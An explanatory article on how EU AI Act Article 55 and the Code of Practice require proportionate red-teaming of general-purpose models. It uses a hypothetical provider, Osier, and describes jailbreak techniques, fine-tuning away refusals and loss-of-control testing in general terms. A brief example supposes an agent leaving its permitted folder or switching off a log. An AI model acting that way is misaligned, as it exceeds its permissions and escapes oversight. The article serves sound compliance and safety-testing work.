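# Proportionate automated and human red-teaming of general-purpose AI models under EU law, and how to document it

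## What EU law requires and what red-teaming is

Red-teaming means testing something by attacking it as a real opponent would. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. Computer security specialists later borrowed it for staged break-ins. In artificial intelligence, it means trying to make a model do something it should not, such as giving practical help with a weapon or deceiving the people who supervise it. The attackers can be people, programs, or people working with programs.

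Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable AI models on the EU market to carry out and document adversarial testing of their models. The Act is a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. The body of the Act covers adversarial testing in less than one sentence, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025.

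### Which companies have the duty

The Act treats AI models separately from the products that companies build with them, and its testing duty applies to the models. A chatbot, for example, is a product that combines a model with a user interface and usually with filters and other components.

Under Article 3(63), a *general-purpose AI model* is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The definition sets no measurable threshold, so the European Commission has added a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model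 with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) typically takes about that much computation. A model above this threshold may still fall outside the definition if it can only do a narrow range of tasks, and a versatile model may qualify even if its training took less computation.

The *provider* is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that never releases its model can still count as having placed it on the market if it uses the model internally to provide a service to customers in the EU. An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more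 than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Most providers have only the basic duties in Article 53, which do not include red-teaming. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

The testing duty applies only to providers of models with *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) limits that term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. For example, a model creates a systemic risk if it would give anyone competent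 help with a nerve agent, but not if it insults a user.

In practice, the line depends mostly on training compute. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

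A provider may contest the presumption with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the duties apply in the meantime and end only if the Commission accepts the argument. Evidence of good safeguards will generally not rebut the presumption because, in the Commission's view, safeguards can bring a systemic risk down to an acceptable level, but the model still presents the risk. Open-source release does not remove the duties at this level either, although it frees providers of less capable models from some of their paperwork.

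### Article 55(1)(a), phrase by phrase

*Article 55*, available in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

"Model evaluation" covers any structured attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. The law introduces adversarial testing with the word "including", so it is one compulsory part of the evaluation, and a provider that did only adversarial testing would not meet the requirement.

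"Standardised protocols" are harder to define. A protocol is a procedure that testers write down in advance so that another team can repeat the test and compare results. Under EU law, the Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows the finished standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models. For now, providers have to take their protocols from the Code, published research and one another, and they should expect to explain their choice.

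The "state of the art" changes as attackers learn new techniques. A provider that takes a set of attacks that looked thorough in 2024 and reruns it unchanged on each new model therefore has a weak claim to be meeting this requirement.

"Conducting and documenting" are two obligations, so a company that attacked its model for months but kept no usable record has met only the first. Annex XI of the Act and, for companies that have signed the Code, the Model Report determine what the AI Office gets to see.

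The words "of the model" matter because a chatbot's filters may block an answer that the underlying model would give, and another company may build on the same model without those filters. On a natural reading, Article 55 therefore requires more than attacks on the finished chatbot, though these are a sensible part of the work.

The closing words set the purpose of the testing. Much commercial red-teaming tests for rude replies, invented refund policies and other embarrassments, which is useful to the company but does not fulfil a duty that concerns systemic risks. "Mitigating" also means that the provider has to act on the weaknesses that successful attacks reveal.

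Article 55 does not set a minimum number of attempts or hours, a split between human and automated testing, or a pass mark. How much testing is enough depends on proportionality, which means matching the effort to the risk.

Recital 114 gives further guidance. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, prints recital 114 beside the article. The recital places the evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so a provider that plans to red-team only after release has misread the law. It also provides for adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Under the Act itself, a company's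 own staff may therefore do all of the attacking, but the Code has a stricter rule on outside evaluators.

### What counts as red-teaming

The Act does not define adversarial testing, though Annex XI gives red-teaming as an example of it. Practitioners share a fairly settled vocabulary. The *target* is the model under test, and the *attacker* is the person or program trying to make it misbehave. A *judge*, which may be a human expert or another AI model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Test teams usually sum up the results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that the judge counted as successes. This rate means little unless the team states what it counted as one attempt and as a success.

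*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests and add external safeguards, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets harmful help despite these safeguards, for instance by disguising the request as fiction or splitting it into pieces that each look harmless.

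Attacking a model's safeguards tests how hard they are to bypass. To measure how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them, developers often test a *helpful-only version*, which has few or no safeguards, and do technical work to bring out its full abilities, which they call *elicitation*. The results can be reassuring on one question and alarming on the other, so testers have to record clearly which question each experiment addressed.

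Several other kinds of test are easy to confuse with red-teaming. Suppose a provider worries that its model could help someone produce a dangerous virus.

Testing might begin with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring key. The team gives the model 300 multiple-choice questions on virology and counts the correct answers. The score indicates what the model knows about the subject. The team isn't trying to get around the model's safeguards, and the questions stay the same whatever the model replies.

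A *human uplift study* measures how much access to a model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers might randomly assign volunteers to two groups and ask both to plan the same harmless laboratory procedure. One group uses only the internet, while the other also uses the model as ordinary users would. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

In a red-team test, a virologist might spend a week trying to get the model to answer questions it should refuse, changing approach after every refusal. The result is a list of the approaches that worked, with the effort each one took and how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions.

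Finally, the provider might hire security specialists to break into its servers and copy the file that holds the model's parameters. The specialists may well call themselves a red team, but they are not testing the model's behaviour. The law deals with the risk of theft separately, in the cybersecurity duty of Article 55(1)(d).

The line between red-teaming and benchmarking is not always clear. Many companies keep a collection of known jailbreaks and run it against each new version of a model. Although every item is an attack, the exercise works like a benchmark because the attacks do not adapt to the model's responses. It costs little and is repeatable, but it measures resistance only to known attacks.

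### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code to give providers a practical way to meet the Act's requirements. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on) is for providers whose models carry systemic risk. Its signatories commit to writing a Framework, a standing document on how they assess and limit systemic risk, and to analysing each model's risks before release.

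Four risks are on every signatory's list, because Appendix 1.4 of the Code specifies them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions

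Signatories must look for other systemic risks as well, but these four set the minimum agenda for a red team.

The Code is less strict than the Act about evaluation methods. Measure 3.2 calls for state-of-the-art evaluations using suitable methods and gives examples. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) paraphrases these as structured questioning, task-based tests, benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of human performance with the model, research on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it), simulations and stand-in tests for classified subjects. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is only one of these examples, but Article 55 of the Act requires it. A signatory can therefore use Measure 3.2 to choose additional methods and decide how to combine them, but cannot replace adversarial testing with benchmarks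 and studies of human performance.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden. However, the Code does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, and the Commission can still find that a signatory following the Code tested a particular model badly.

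According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), about 26 companies were in the first group of signatories, and Meta had already said it would not sign. In September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is still absent, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Any provider of general-purpose models may sign, so Article 55 does not necessarily apply to every company on the list.

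Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duty to test. Article 55(2) requires them to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission expects them to explain why their means are adequate. For red-teaming, they have to justify both their testing and the standard by which they judge it sufficient. They could use the Code's methods without signing it, and those may well be the easiest to justify.

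### The dates, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before that date into compliance. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as one model, so a version released in 2026 may still fall under the later deadline.

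In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus postpones the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, but leaves Articles 51 to 55 on general-purpose models and their starting date unchanged. In the chapter on these models, it rewrites only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

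From 2 December 2026, the Act as amended by the Omnibus prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Testing those safeguards could itself produce illegal material. According to Recital 13 of the Omnibus, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence for such work. A provider planning these tests therefore needs to check the criminal law of the country where its testers work.

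The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. During the first year, it had promised to treat signatories still implementing the Code as acting in good faith. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes a quick change of tone in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their obligations under Article 55.

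## How the amount of testing is scaled to the risk

Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act, which sets out what codes of practice should cover, requires the measures for assessing and managing systemic risks to be proportionate to those risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* repeats this principle in recital (c) of its Safety and Security chapter. Under that recital, signatories should examine larger risks more closely and document them in more detail, and they need not repeat an earlier assessment that still fits the model.

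A signatory to the Code has to work out how much testing a model needs by applying several rules, some of which raise the effort and some of which lower it. Neither text contains a formula for this, and the Code has no table that converts a risk level into a number of attacks or hours.

### The default standard

Many of the Code's measures call for something "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines more strictly than the word suggests. An appropriate measure is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether the signatory uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk currently accept as the best. The "state of the art" is a higher standard, the forefront of research, governance and technology. A new kind of jailbreak that academics have just published may therefore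 belong to the state of the art before any provider routinely tests for it.

According to recital (a), appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. For example, if the helpful-only version of a small model gets most basic questions about handling viruses wrong, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities, that simple test may be enough to rule out the risk that the model could give expert help with a biological weapon, and weeks of jailbreaking would add little.

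If the model does well on a test of factual knowledge, that does not show whether it can guide someone through laboratory work, so the provider then has to use more demanding methods. Testing with a stored set of old jailbreaks cannot rule out a risk, because a new one might work.

### Light checks and full assessments

Measure 1.2 describes two levels of assessment. The lighter one runs throughout a model's life, at *trigger points* that the signatory chooses and justifies in its Framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users, access to a new tool or an increase in inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce its answers). These checks can be fully automated and don't have to meet the quality rules in Appendix 3, which cover scientific rigour, elicitation and the testers' qualifications.

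A full assessment has four steps. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one with evaluations that meet the requirements of Appendix 3, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Signatories must complete this process before they place a model on the market. They repeat it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because they have trained it further, a serious incident has occurred or researchers have found a much better way to test for the risk. If a signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines this justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. Each signatory must also normally reassess the most capable of its models on the market every six months, though it can skip this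 for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. Signatories may reuse earlier results that are still valid.

The light checks help the signatory decide when a full assessment is due. If they produce worrying results, Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to look more broadly or deeply, or to run the whole process again. A provider that checks its models only every three months could miss a jump in ability if it connects a model to a new tool the day after a check.

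### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories divide each of the four specified risks into *tiers* defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The Framework also outlines the safeguards each tier requires. For other systemic risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers don't suit those risks.

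METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such tiers might look like. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for developers and stresses that the Code does not prescribe the template's thresholds. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

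The tier for chemical and biological weapons is harder to measure. A model reaches it if it gives non-experts interactive, expert-level guidance that significantly improves their chances with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Nobody can test that directly, so METR compares a model's scores on biological benchmarks with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models took precautions in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had reached a similar level. METR presumes that any model with similar scores has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, indicates otherwise.

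A model that reaches a tier can still go on sale, but only if the provider puts that tier's safeguards in place and finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Measurements can be wrong, so signatories must also include a *safety margin*. It must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

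As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider uses METR's cyber tier, which has a threshold of eight hours, and measures its new model at five. In the past, outside users have got about 1.2 times as much out of the provider's models as its own testers did. The provider also expects better tools to improve the result by a factor of 1.5 before the next assessment. With this margin, the estimate becomes 5 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 9 hours, so the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier.

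### How much depends on the safeguards

The rule in Appendix 3.3 affects red-teaming most directly. It requires signatories to test their safeguards more broadly and deeply the more the decision to accept a risk depends on them. This includes testing under attack, for example by using jailbreaks or by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further) to remove its refusals.

If a model could not give useful help with a weapon even without safeguards, a successful jailbreak adds little risk, so the provider should put most of its effort into checking that the model lacks this ability. If the model could give such help, the provider's case for release depends on the safeguards, and it has to find out how easily people can defeat them.

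The provider must consider how well the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective. For example, a filter that stopped every attack in March may fail against a method published in June.

The amount of testing also depends on how the provider releases the model. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough under attack, taking into account the "release and distribution strategy". A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter requests, close suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. It can also start with a small group of vetted users, which limits the harm from anything the red team missed. If it lets customers fine-tune the model or download its parameters, people have more ways to remove the safeguards, so the red team has more attacks to test.

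### Models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one

A provider can do less for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code calls the earlier model a *safe reference model* and the new one a *similarly safe or safer model*. The provider compares the two separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify for biology but not for cyber offence.

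The reference model must have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model on the market before 10 July 2025 can also be used as the reference. This is lenient, because providers did not have to put those models through the Code's process. In both cases the provider must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

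The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference, including in the safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to believe that it has grown.

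Benchmarks usually measure ability, so a model could pass the second condition while being much easier to jailbreak. The third condition should rule this out, but it refers to *known* differences, and a provider that never attacked the new model wouldn't know of any. The safer reading is that the provider should at least run the same attacks on both models. The provider has to do some adversarial testing anyway, because Article 55 contains no exception for similarly safe models.

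*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. If the company can show that Opus, its largest model, is safe and gives the smaller Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, the speaker expects the smaller two to need very little extra work. The Code only partly supports this. Similarly safe models are exempt from outside testing and some reporting, and their provider can reuse results that still apply, but no clause exempts the provider from running its own evaluations. If the model they are compared with later stops qualifying as a reference, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

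Recital (h) provides for simpler ways to comply for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up. These companies can write less detailed Model Reports, organise risk management more simply and ask the AI Office for help with arranging external tests. The testing standard stays the same because a small company can release a model as dangerous as a large company's.

### A minor update

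A hypothetical company, Osier, has signed the Code. Its model Osier 3 went on the market in early 2026 after a full assessment found it was below every risk tier, even without its safeguards. A few months later, Osier trains the model a little further to write better business documents and calls the result Osier 3.1. The update has the same filters, tools and customers as Osier 3.

The Commission counts Osier 3 and Osier 3.1 as one model, but Appendix 2 compares individual versions, so Osier 3 can be the reference model for Osier 3.1.

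Every new version is a trigger point in Osier's Framework. The team runs short benchmarks for the four specified risks and finds no change. It also runs 2,000 stored attacks against each version. Forty succeed against Osier 3 and 43 against Osier 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Osier records its reasons for keeping the existing assessment and releases the update after a few days' work.

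Now suppose that 180 of the attacks succeed against Osier 3.1. The extra training has made the model more likely to complete any document, including some that it should refuse to write. The benchmarks still show no increase in ability, but Osier now knows of a difference in the safeguards and has to investigate it. Osier might spend two weeks on new attacks and retrain the refusals. It probably doesn't need to repeat the whole assessment, because Osier 3's safety never depended on refusals. If it had depended on them, the same result would be a reason to stop the release.

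*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose parameters anyone can download, similarly advises developers to retest the affected components, rather than simply rely on old results, after any material change to the training data, later stages of training, architecture, tools or form of release.

### A new top model

Osier's next model, Osier 4, is its most capable yet. Its training took 6 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. It can read text and images, search the web and run code. Osier plans to release it in spring 2027 through a chatbot and an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The parameters will stay on Osier's servers.

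Osier first tests a helpful-only version to find out what the model can do. It measures three hours on the cyber challenges. With the same factors as in the earlier example, the safety margin raises this to 5.4 hours, below the threshold of eight. The results for loss of control and harmful manipulation are also below their tiers.

In biology, by contrast, the helpful-only version scores about as high as the models on METR's list, and the team's biologists conclude that it could guide a beginner through work that used to require an expert. Osier 3 scored much lower, so Osier can't use it as a reference model for this risk. If the new model had no safeguards, Osier would have to judge the risk unacceptable and could not release it.

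Osier believes four safeguards make the risk acceptable. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a filter checks questions and answers for hazardous biology. Staff monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Professional biologists can get fuller answers only after Osier has checked who they are.

Because the decision to release the model depends on these safeguards, Appendix 3.3 requires Osier to test them very thoroughly. At the chemical and biological tier of METR's template, for example, a developer must verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful questions. Three thousand hours, for instance, is about a month's work for nineteen people. METR warns that even the template's measures may not be enough for this tier.

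Osier also has to test the special access for biologists, since an attacker could steal an account or lie about their job. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that evaluators often overlook this kind of access and have mostly focused their biological risk evaluations on the standard public version.

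For cyber offence, Osier can spend less time attacking the safeguards, because its decision depends mainly on the finding that the model is below the tier. Osier needs good evidence for that finding. If the testers missed a technique that would double the model's score, the result with the margin would be 10.8 hours, and Osier would need much more safeguard testing for that risk too.

### A model with downloadable parameters

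Osier also wants to publish the parameters, or *weights*, of a smaller model called Osier Open. Anyone will be able to run it on their own computers without Osier's filters or account checks, and to fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Osier will not be able to recall the copies if it later discovers a problem.

Most of Osier 4's safeguards are therefore irrelevant to the decision. The testers should assume that an attacker will remove the refusals, and should measure what the model can do afterwards. They should also fine-tune it on relevant scientific material, as a determined attacker might, because this could add biological knowledge that the model lacks at release.

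Some safeguards may still work after publication. For example, Osier could remove hazardous biology from the training data so that the model never learns it. The red team would then try to put the missing knowledge back and record how much data, computation and skill this takes.

If the modified model stays well below every tier, spending months looking for jailbreaks is of little use, since people who can retrain a model do not need them. But the margin below each tier should be wider than for Osier 4, because methods for improving published models will keep developing for years. If Osier Open reached the chemical and biological tier, METR's template would rule out publishing its weights.

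Osier Open would not qualify as a similarly safe model just by scoring lower than Osier 3 on benchmarks. It lacks Osier 3's filters and monitoring, which is a known difference in safeguards, so Osier would have to show that their absence doesn't materially increase the risk. Osier has a reasonable argument, since Osier 3 was below every tier without them, but Osier 3's tests would have to include fine-tuning by a skilled attacker.

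### Providers set their own tiers

The whole procedure depends on thresholds that providers choose, and critics doubt that this is a sound basis for regulation. A provider that sets its biological tier very high can conclude that its model falls below that tier, and Appendix 3.3 then requires less testing of the safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' frameworks differ in how they define tiers and thresholds, how often they require evaluations and how large a buffer they leave below each threshold. Two companies could therefore test identical models and reach different conclusions. According to GovAI, providers also have wide discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes the results hard to compare. GovAI recommends that providers link each capability threshold to a named response and use a standard format to report how much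 a model helps people with dangerous biology.

Some of the choices look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a task meant to measure its dangerous abilities, so the testers could not tell whether the model could do it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice.

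Suppose a model solves 45 out of 100 tasks and refuses another 20. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes, so the model scores 65%. A company that counts them as failures would report 45%. If the tier begins at 60%, the model reaches it only under OpenAI's method.

The Code requires providers to justify their tiers in the Framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If they change a tier, they must record the date and the reason. A provider could still raise a threshold after seeing a bad result, but the AI Office would be able to see the change.

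These rules are much less useful against a tier that was initially set too high. The AI Office would have to challenge the provider's justification, and Martino Lena points out that the Code leaves providers considerable room to decide what counts as adequate. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where providers make these judgements and require them to explain their decision at each one. The Office could then at least see which companies regularly make the less cautious choice. She opposes having regulators impose fixed safety standards because the technology changes too quickly.

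### The compute threshold may include weaker models

The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter said in July 2025 that they had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover many models that were no longer among the most advanced, and cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years.

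They suggested that the Commission update the threshold, add capability-based criteria, or give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. They also wanted the Commission to state that it would enforce these duties only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

Proportionality lets the provider of a weaker model concentrate on showing what the model cannot do and put less effort into attacking its safeguards, because the model will probably be below most tiers. But the provider still has to carry out a full assessment and keep its Framework up to date.

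The rules on similarly safe models help established companies more than newcomers. A company that already has an assessed model can use it as a reference for its next one. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own and can use a competitor's only if it has enough information about that model. Being able to download the weights may not be enough, because the newcomer may still know little about how the competitor trained the model. The companies whose models are furthest from the frontier may therefore benefit least from these rules.

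### Marginal-risk clauses

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that gives a certain kind of dangerous help, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers the general idea sensible, for instance when researchers compare people who have a model with people who don't.

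According to GovAI, some companies' frameworks now allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a criminal would use the competitor's model instead, so strict safeguards would inconvenience legitimate users and prevent little harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause of this kind from OpenAI's framework. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

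These conditions prevent OpenAI from falling below its competitor, but the least careful company still influences the level for everyone else. If several companies have similar clauses, each can point to another's decision, and the total risk can grow even though each company adds only a little. A second model can also cause harm that the first did not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains easy to jailbreak. It adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

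The wording of the Code gives such clauses little support. Measure 4.1 requires the risks "stemming from the model" to be acceptable, with no deduction for risks that other models already pose. Commitment 6, on protecting models from theft, does include a marginal-risk rule, which exempts a provider if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. Commitment 5, on safeguards against misuse, has no such exemption, which suggests that the drafters did not intend one there.

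Providers have a counter-argument in the Act, which limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. If an ability is common among freely available models, a provider could argue that it no longer creates a systemic risk. One careless competitor would not be enough to prove this, however, because the claim is about the whole market.

The AI Office discussed these marginal-risk clauses with providers on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where the Office and the Code's signatories discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office would accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The report does not give examples of such circumstances.

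Suppose that, a month before Osier 4 launches, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at biology. Osier now wants to remove its biology filter, which sometimes blocks harmless questions from students. Osier would have to persuade the AI Office that the situation is exceptional and that the remaining safeguards are adequate. If its Framework contained a clause like OpenAI's, it would also have to show that Osier 4 was still better protected than the competitor's model. The most direct way to show this is to have the same red team attack both models, so relying on the clause could mean more testing before the launch.

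## Choosing what to attack, and with what resources

Osier plans to spend thousands of hours attacking Osier 4's biology safeguards, but the red team would not know where to begin if told only to "test for biological weapons risk". They need to know who might misuse the model, what that person can already do, and which version of the model they could reach. Measure 2.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to write *systemic risk scenarios*, which describe how each risk could come about. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be appropriate to the risk. Under Measure 3.3, signatories then use the scenarios to work out the steps that could lead from the model to the harm.

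### From a scenario to a test plan

In its template for arguing that a model's cyber risk is acceptable, the UK government's AI Security Institute divides the risk into combinations of a threat actor, a harm vector (the means of attack) and a target. A red team can start with the harm and work back to the point where a model would make a difference.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses real cases to choose what to test. The researchers searched incident databases for typical features of fraud and cybercrime, such as what the criminal wants from the victim and whether the crime requires a long relationship. They also considered which stage of the crime AI would help most. After consulting law enforcement and policy experts, they chose three scenarios and wrote each one for three types of criminal, giving nine variants to test.

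The next step is to describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses six attributes: technical sophistication, subject knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. It helps to separate technical skill from subject knowledge, because the same model would remove one obstacle for a good programmer who knows no biology and a different one for a virologist who does not know how to get past a filter.

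Attacker profiles are more useful when they include numbers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only projects of more than two weeks as serious attempts. The Code's glossary describes a much stronger attacker, roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. The Code uses this profile for protecting models against theft, but a provider could apply it to a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to attack a hospital.

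The profile helps determine how the attacker reaches the model. Someone with a free chatbot account has to get past all of its filters, which someone with a stolen copy of the weights can avoid entirely. The team must therefore choose which versions to test. Under the Code's glossary, the versions relevant to risk assessment are generally the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use.

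The team should define success before it starts. In Clymer and colleagues' method, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attack, and keep it from the people who build the safeguards. The red team can use any wording and combine information from several conversations. Graders score the result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a version without safeguards), so a model that complies but gives useless instructions scores close to 0. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it must justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the model to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

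Finally, the plan needs a stopping rule. Under METR's template, developers measuring the abilities of an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) continue until performance levels off or the computation costs as much as paying a skilled human to do the task. A safeguard test has no natural end, because testers might always find a jailbreak in the next hour. The team therefore has to fix a budget in advance, justify it by what the attacker could spend, and decide what to do if an attack succeeds.

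### What the model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards hold

A red team can ask three different questions about the same risk, and each needs a different target.

Testers use a model's helpful-only version to find out what it *can* do, because refusals would hide some of its abilities. They might ask it to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one.

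A model's tendencies matter most for loss of control, where there may be no human attacker. Suppose a customer asks Osier 4 to repair a backup program and lets it edit only one folder. Testers want to know whether the model will go into other folders, or switch off a log that slows it down. They need to test the model as customers will use it, with the same standing instructions, tools and permissions. The helpful-only version is a poor substitute because the training that removed its refusals may have changed other behaviour too.

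To find out whether the safeguards work, testers attack the version that the provider will release, with every filter and account check in place. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes hiring expert red-teamers to try to get past all of the company's defences end to end. Testing each filter separately would not show whether the next filter catches an attack that gets past the first.

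Even if nobody manages to jailbreak Osier 4, Osier still doesn't know what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If the model behaves well in thousands of ordinary office tasks, that doesn't show that it would resist a determined attacker, because no user in those tasks was trying to manipulate it. A biology filter that stops every attack doesn't prevent an agent from deleting files.

Developers use these results to support different arguments for release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes arguments that a model cannot do something, that it cannot do it with safeguards in place, and that it would consistently behave well even if it could. Osier can use the first argument for cyber offence, but has to rely on safeguards for biology.

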